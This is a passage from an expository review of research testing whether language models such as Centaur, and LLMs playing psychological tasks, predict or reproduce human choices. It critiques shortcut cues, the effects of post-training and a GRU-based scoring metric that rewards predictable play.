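Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the task from the text. In other tasks, it did poorly when they removed the person's earlier choices.

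Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks where Centaur had done best:

| Change to the text | Tasks (of 4) where Centaur beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| Removed the instructions | 4 |
| Replaced them with an order always to answer "J" | 4 |
| Removed everything except the choices | 2 |

They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions.

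Centaur should not be expected to fall to chance in these tests, though, because people repeat themselves and even a perfect model of people would use their earlier choices. Centaur's training also rewarded it for predicting what people did, not for following instructions in the text. Its predictions were best with the full text in all four tasks, so it did use some of the other information.

The tests are stronger evidence against the claim that good predictions show an understanding of the task. A model can predict choices well while reacting far too little to rewards, as the fine-tuned language model did in the simulated bandit described earlier.

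The Centaur team had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published. The closest thing to a reply is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices better than its starting model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This makes it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised its training tasks. But extrapolating from earlier choices would also help on new tasks, so the result doesn't show whether Centaur uses a shortcut.

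Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that it lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A network can measure how human some choices look without explaining them, but only if it is right about behaviour.

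### When Centaur plays for itself

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play three games using its own choices. In the Horizon Task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. They considered the scores equivalent because the difference was reliably under 3 points. That test was lenient, since 3 points is about one standard deviation of people's scores. In the two-stage task, Centaur's runs ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as people's do.

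Namazova and colleagues got worse results with Centaur. In their version of the Horizon Task, it did not reproduce the difference between people's choices in long and short games. In a reversal task, Centaur sometimes kept choosing the same option after that option's rewards had dropped. The original Llama predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted better when it played.

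The two teams' results for the Horizon Task are compatible, because a player can earn about the same total as people do while choosing differently. The reversal result is weaker evidence about people because the comparison data came from a simulated Q-learner, but it does show that a model's play can get worse even as it improves at replay.

### Assistants predict people less well

Most language models that people use have gone through post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. To test the effect of post-training, Binz and colleagues again used replay, this time with Psych-201, a larger dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

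Post-trained models nearly always predicted people less well than the base models they came from. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small but have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving.

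Post-training must have changed which answers the models treat as most likely, because they picked the right choice less often afterwards. It may also make models put too much probability on the most likely answer, when people are more variable, but that alone would not change which answer is most likely or how often the models pick the right choice.

The team also gave the model a description of each person, including age, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers. This hardly changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. So, at least with this kind of prompt, telling a language model that a player has depression does not replace fitting a model to that player's choices.

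### Scoring a language model's own games

In *mini-psych-agent*, Yi-Fei Cao, Hanbo Xie, Tianxin Huang and Jian-Qiao Zhu built 25 psychological tasks that a language model can play, in which each choice affects what happens next. The tasks include bandits, memory tests, gambling and bargaining. For each task, they fitted one GRU to people's choices and tested it on other people's choices.

Three language models played: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, all without extended reasoning. Each played with five memory set-ups:

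| Set-up | What the model sees besides the rules and the current trial |
|---|---|
| Stateless | Nothing |
| Cumulative | The whole game so far |
| Window | The last six records |
| Retrieval | The six records whose wording is most like the current trial |
| Surprise | Summaries of earlier stretches, and full records since the last surprising event |

On each trial, the GRU receives the language model's own history and gives a probability to its next choice. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

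S = (1/T) × sum of log P(choice the language model made)

where T is the number of choices. This is the negative log-likelihood with the sign reversed, so higher is better and 0 is the maximum.

Some tasks are easier to predict than others, so Cao and colleagues also put the score on a common scale, which they call completeness:

completeness = (S of the language model − S of random choices) / (S of people − S of random choices)

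If random choices score −1.15, people −0.45 and a language model −0.60, the language model's completeness is 0.55 / 0.70, or about 0.79. Random choices have a completeness of 0 and people have a completeness of 1, but values above 1 are possible.

Across the 23 tasks where players choose from a fixed set of options, average completeness was 0.664 without memory and 0.885 with it. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 1.005 with the Cumulative set-up, slightly above the human benchmark of 1, but this doesn't mean its choices were more human than people's.

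### Why predictable choices score well

The trouble is that the score rewards a player for always making the most common choice. Suppose that in some situation, the GRU predicts that people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. Three players would get these average scores:

| Player chooses A | S | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 70% of the time | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
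| Always | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The second player behaves exactly like people, but the third gets the best score. Entropy measures how unpredictable a player's choices are. KL divergence measures how far the player's probabilities are from the GRU's. On average, the three quantities are related by

S = −entropy − KL divergence

so a player can raise S either by becoming more like people or by becoming more predictable. In a replay test, the same overconfidence would lower a language model's score, because people sometimes choose B.

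To separate the two effects, Cao and colleagues needed the probabilities behind each choice, which they could get for DeepSeek and Qwen on 20 tasks but not for GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the Cumulative, Window and Surprise set-ups, between 76% and 95% of the gain in S came from more predictable choices. Under Retrieval, the choices became more predictable but moved further from the GRU's probabilities.

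Cumulative memory brought both models slightly closer to people, with KL divergence falling from 0.200 to 0.146 for DeepSeek and from 0.166 to 0.136 for Qwen. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So the rise in completeness from 0.664 to 0.885 is poor evidence that memory makes language models choose more like people.

Scores for some very simple players confirm the problem:

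| Player, averaged over 20 tasks | S | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| People not used in training | −0.438 | About 0 |
| Always makes the GRU's most probable choice | −0.130 | 0.130 |
| Repeats one choice throughout (the best one for each task) | −0.297 | 0.297 |
| Chooses at random | −1.151 | 0.302 |
| DeepSeek, Cumulative | −0.409 | 0.146 |
| Qwen, Cumulative | −0.555 | 0.136 |

A player that never changes its answer scored at least as well as people in 17 of the 20 tasks.

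### The N-back test

In the N-back test, for example, players watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Someone who always answers "non-match" gets every non-match right and every match wrong, so their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on matches and on non-matches, is 50%, no better than chance.

That strategy scores −0.249, compared with −0.458 for real people, which means the GRU typically gave the constant answer a probability of about 78% and people's actual answers about 63%. People also sometimes answer "match", and those answers are harder to predict.

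Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna couldn't see the earlier letters, and it answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was only 49.7%, but its score of −0.365 was better than people's. With Cumulative memory, it started doing the task and its balanced accuracy rose to 77.5%, but its score fell to −0.472, meaning it was rated as less human.

KL divergence avoids much of this because it also rises when a player is too consistent. The player that always answers "non-match" has a KL divergence of 0.249, almost as bad as random answers at 0.259. For DeepSeek, Cumulative memory hardly changed S (from −0.486 to −0.467), but it reduced the KL divergence from 0.265 to 0.042.

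A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that choices are humanlike. A player that always makes the GRU's most probable choice averages 0.130, lower than either language model with any memory set-up, although no person is that consistent. Researchers also can't calculate the divergence for a closed model whose probabilities are unavailable. Even for DeepSeek and Qwen, the team had to resend each saved prompt to recover the probabilities, and a second way of estimating the divergence gave somewhat different results.

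### Games that people would not have played

Both measures depend on the GRU correctly predicting what people would do after the language model's history. If few people have had such a history, the GRU's probabilities are extrapolations. Testing the GRU on new people doesn't check these extrapolations, because those people's games resemble the training data.

In one comparison, Cao and colleagues had DeepSeek and Qwen propose choices while the game followed a history sampled from the GRU, and the proposals differed from the GRU's choices 43% to 53% of the time. When the language models made their own choices in a game with two stages of doors, they faced different second-stage options from those in the replayed game in about two-thirds of rounds. The highest-scoring memory set-up also changed between replay and real play in four of eight cases.

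A language model's odd behaviour can make its later choices look more human. The GRU predicts from the player's history, so after a long run of the same choice it may predict another repeat, as it would for a very repetitive person. A player that always made the same choice scored much better in the 20 tasks where it created its own history than in four tasks where every player was scored on the same GRU-generated histories. In those four tasks, the best constant choice scored only −1.28, compared with −0.69 for choices sampled from the GRU. The two sets of tasks differ, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they fit this explanation. KL divergence wouldn't remove the problem, because it relies on the same predictions.

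In the door game, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna with Cumulative memory had a completeness of 1.249, yet it repeated its first door 95.8% of the time. The GRU repeated its first door about half the time when it played by itself.

The GRUs may also be inaccurate models of people. In one task, where players pay to reveal information before choosing a gamble, a simpler machine-learning method predicted people's choices better than the GRU did. And if a GRU underestimates how strongly people react to rewards, as in the simulated bandit, it will make a language model that ignores rewards look more human than it is.

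One safeguard is to compare whole games. Cao and colleagues chose 44 features of play in nine tasks, such as how often a player switches, and checked whether each language model fell within the range the GRU produced when it played by itself. The share of features in range was 53% without memory but only 34% to 47% with it, mostly because the language models repeated themselves too much. Memory therefore made the models look less human by this measure, although it raised their completeness.

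Some differences between people and language models are visible without a fitted network. In a game where each pump adds a point but may burst the balloon, people attempted about 37 pumps per balloon, while the language models averaged between 1.5 and 5.3, depending on the model and memory set-up.

Researchers could test the GRUs more directly by giving people the language models' histories and recording what those people choose next. The experiment could dictate the early choices, as the Horizon Task does, and then let people choose freely. People may respond differently to choices they didn't make themselves, so researchers would also need a comparison group that had to follow ordinary human histories.
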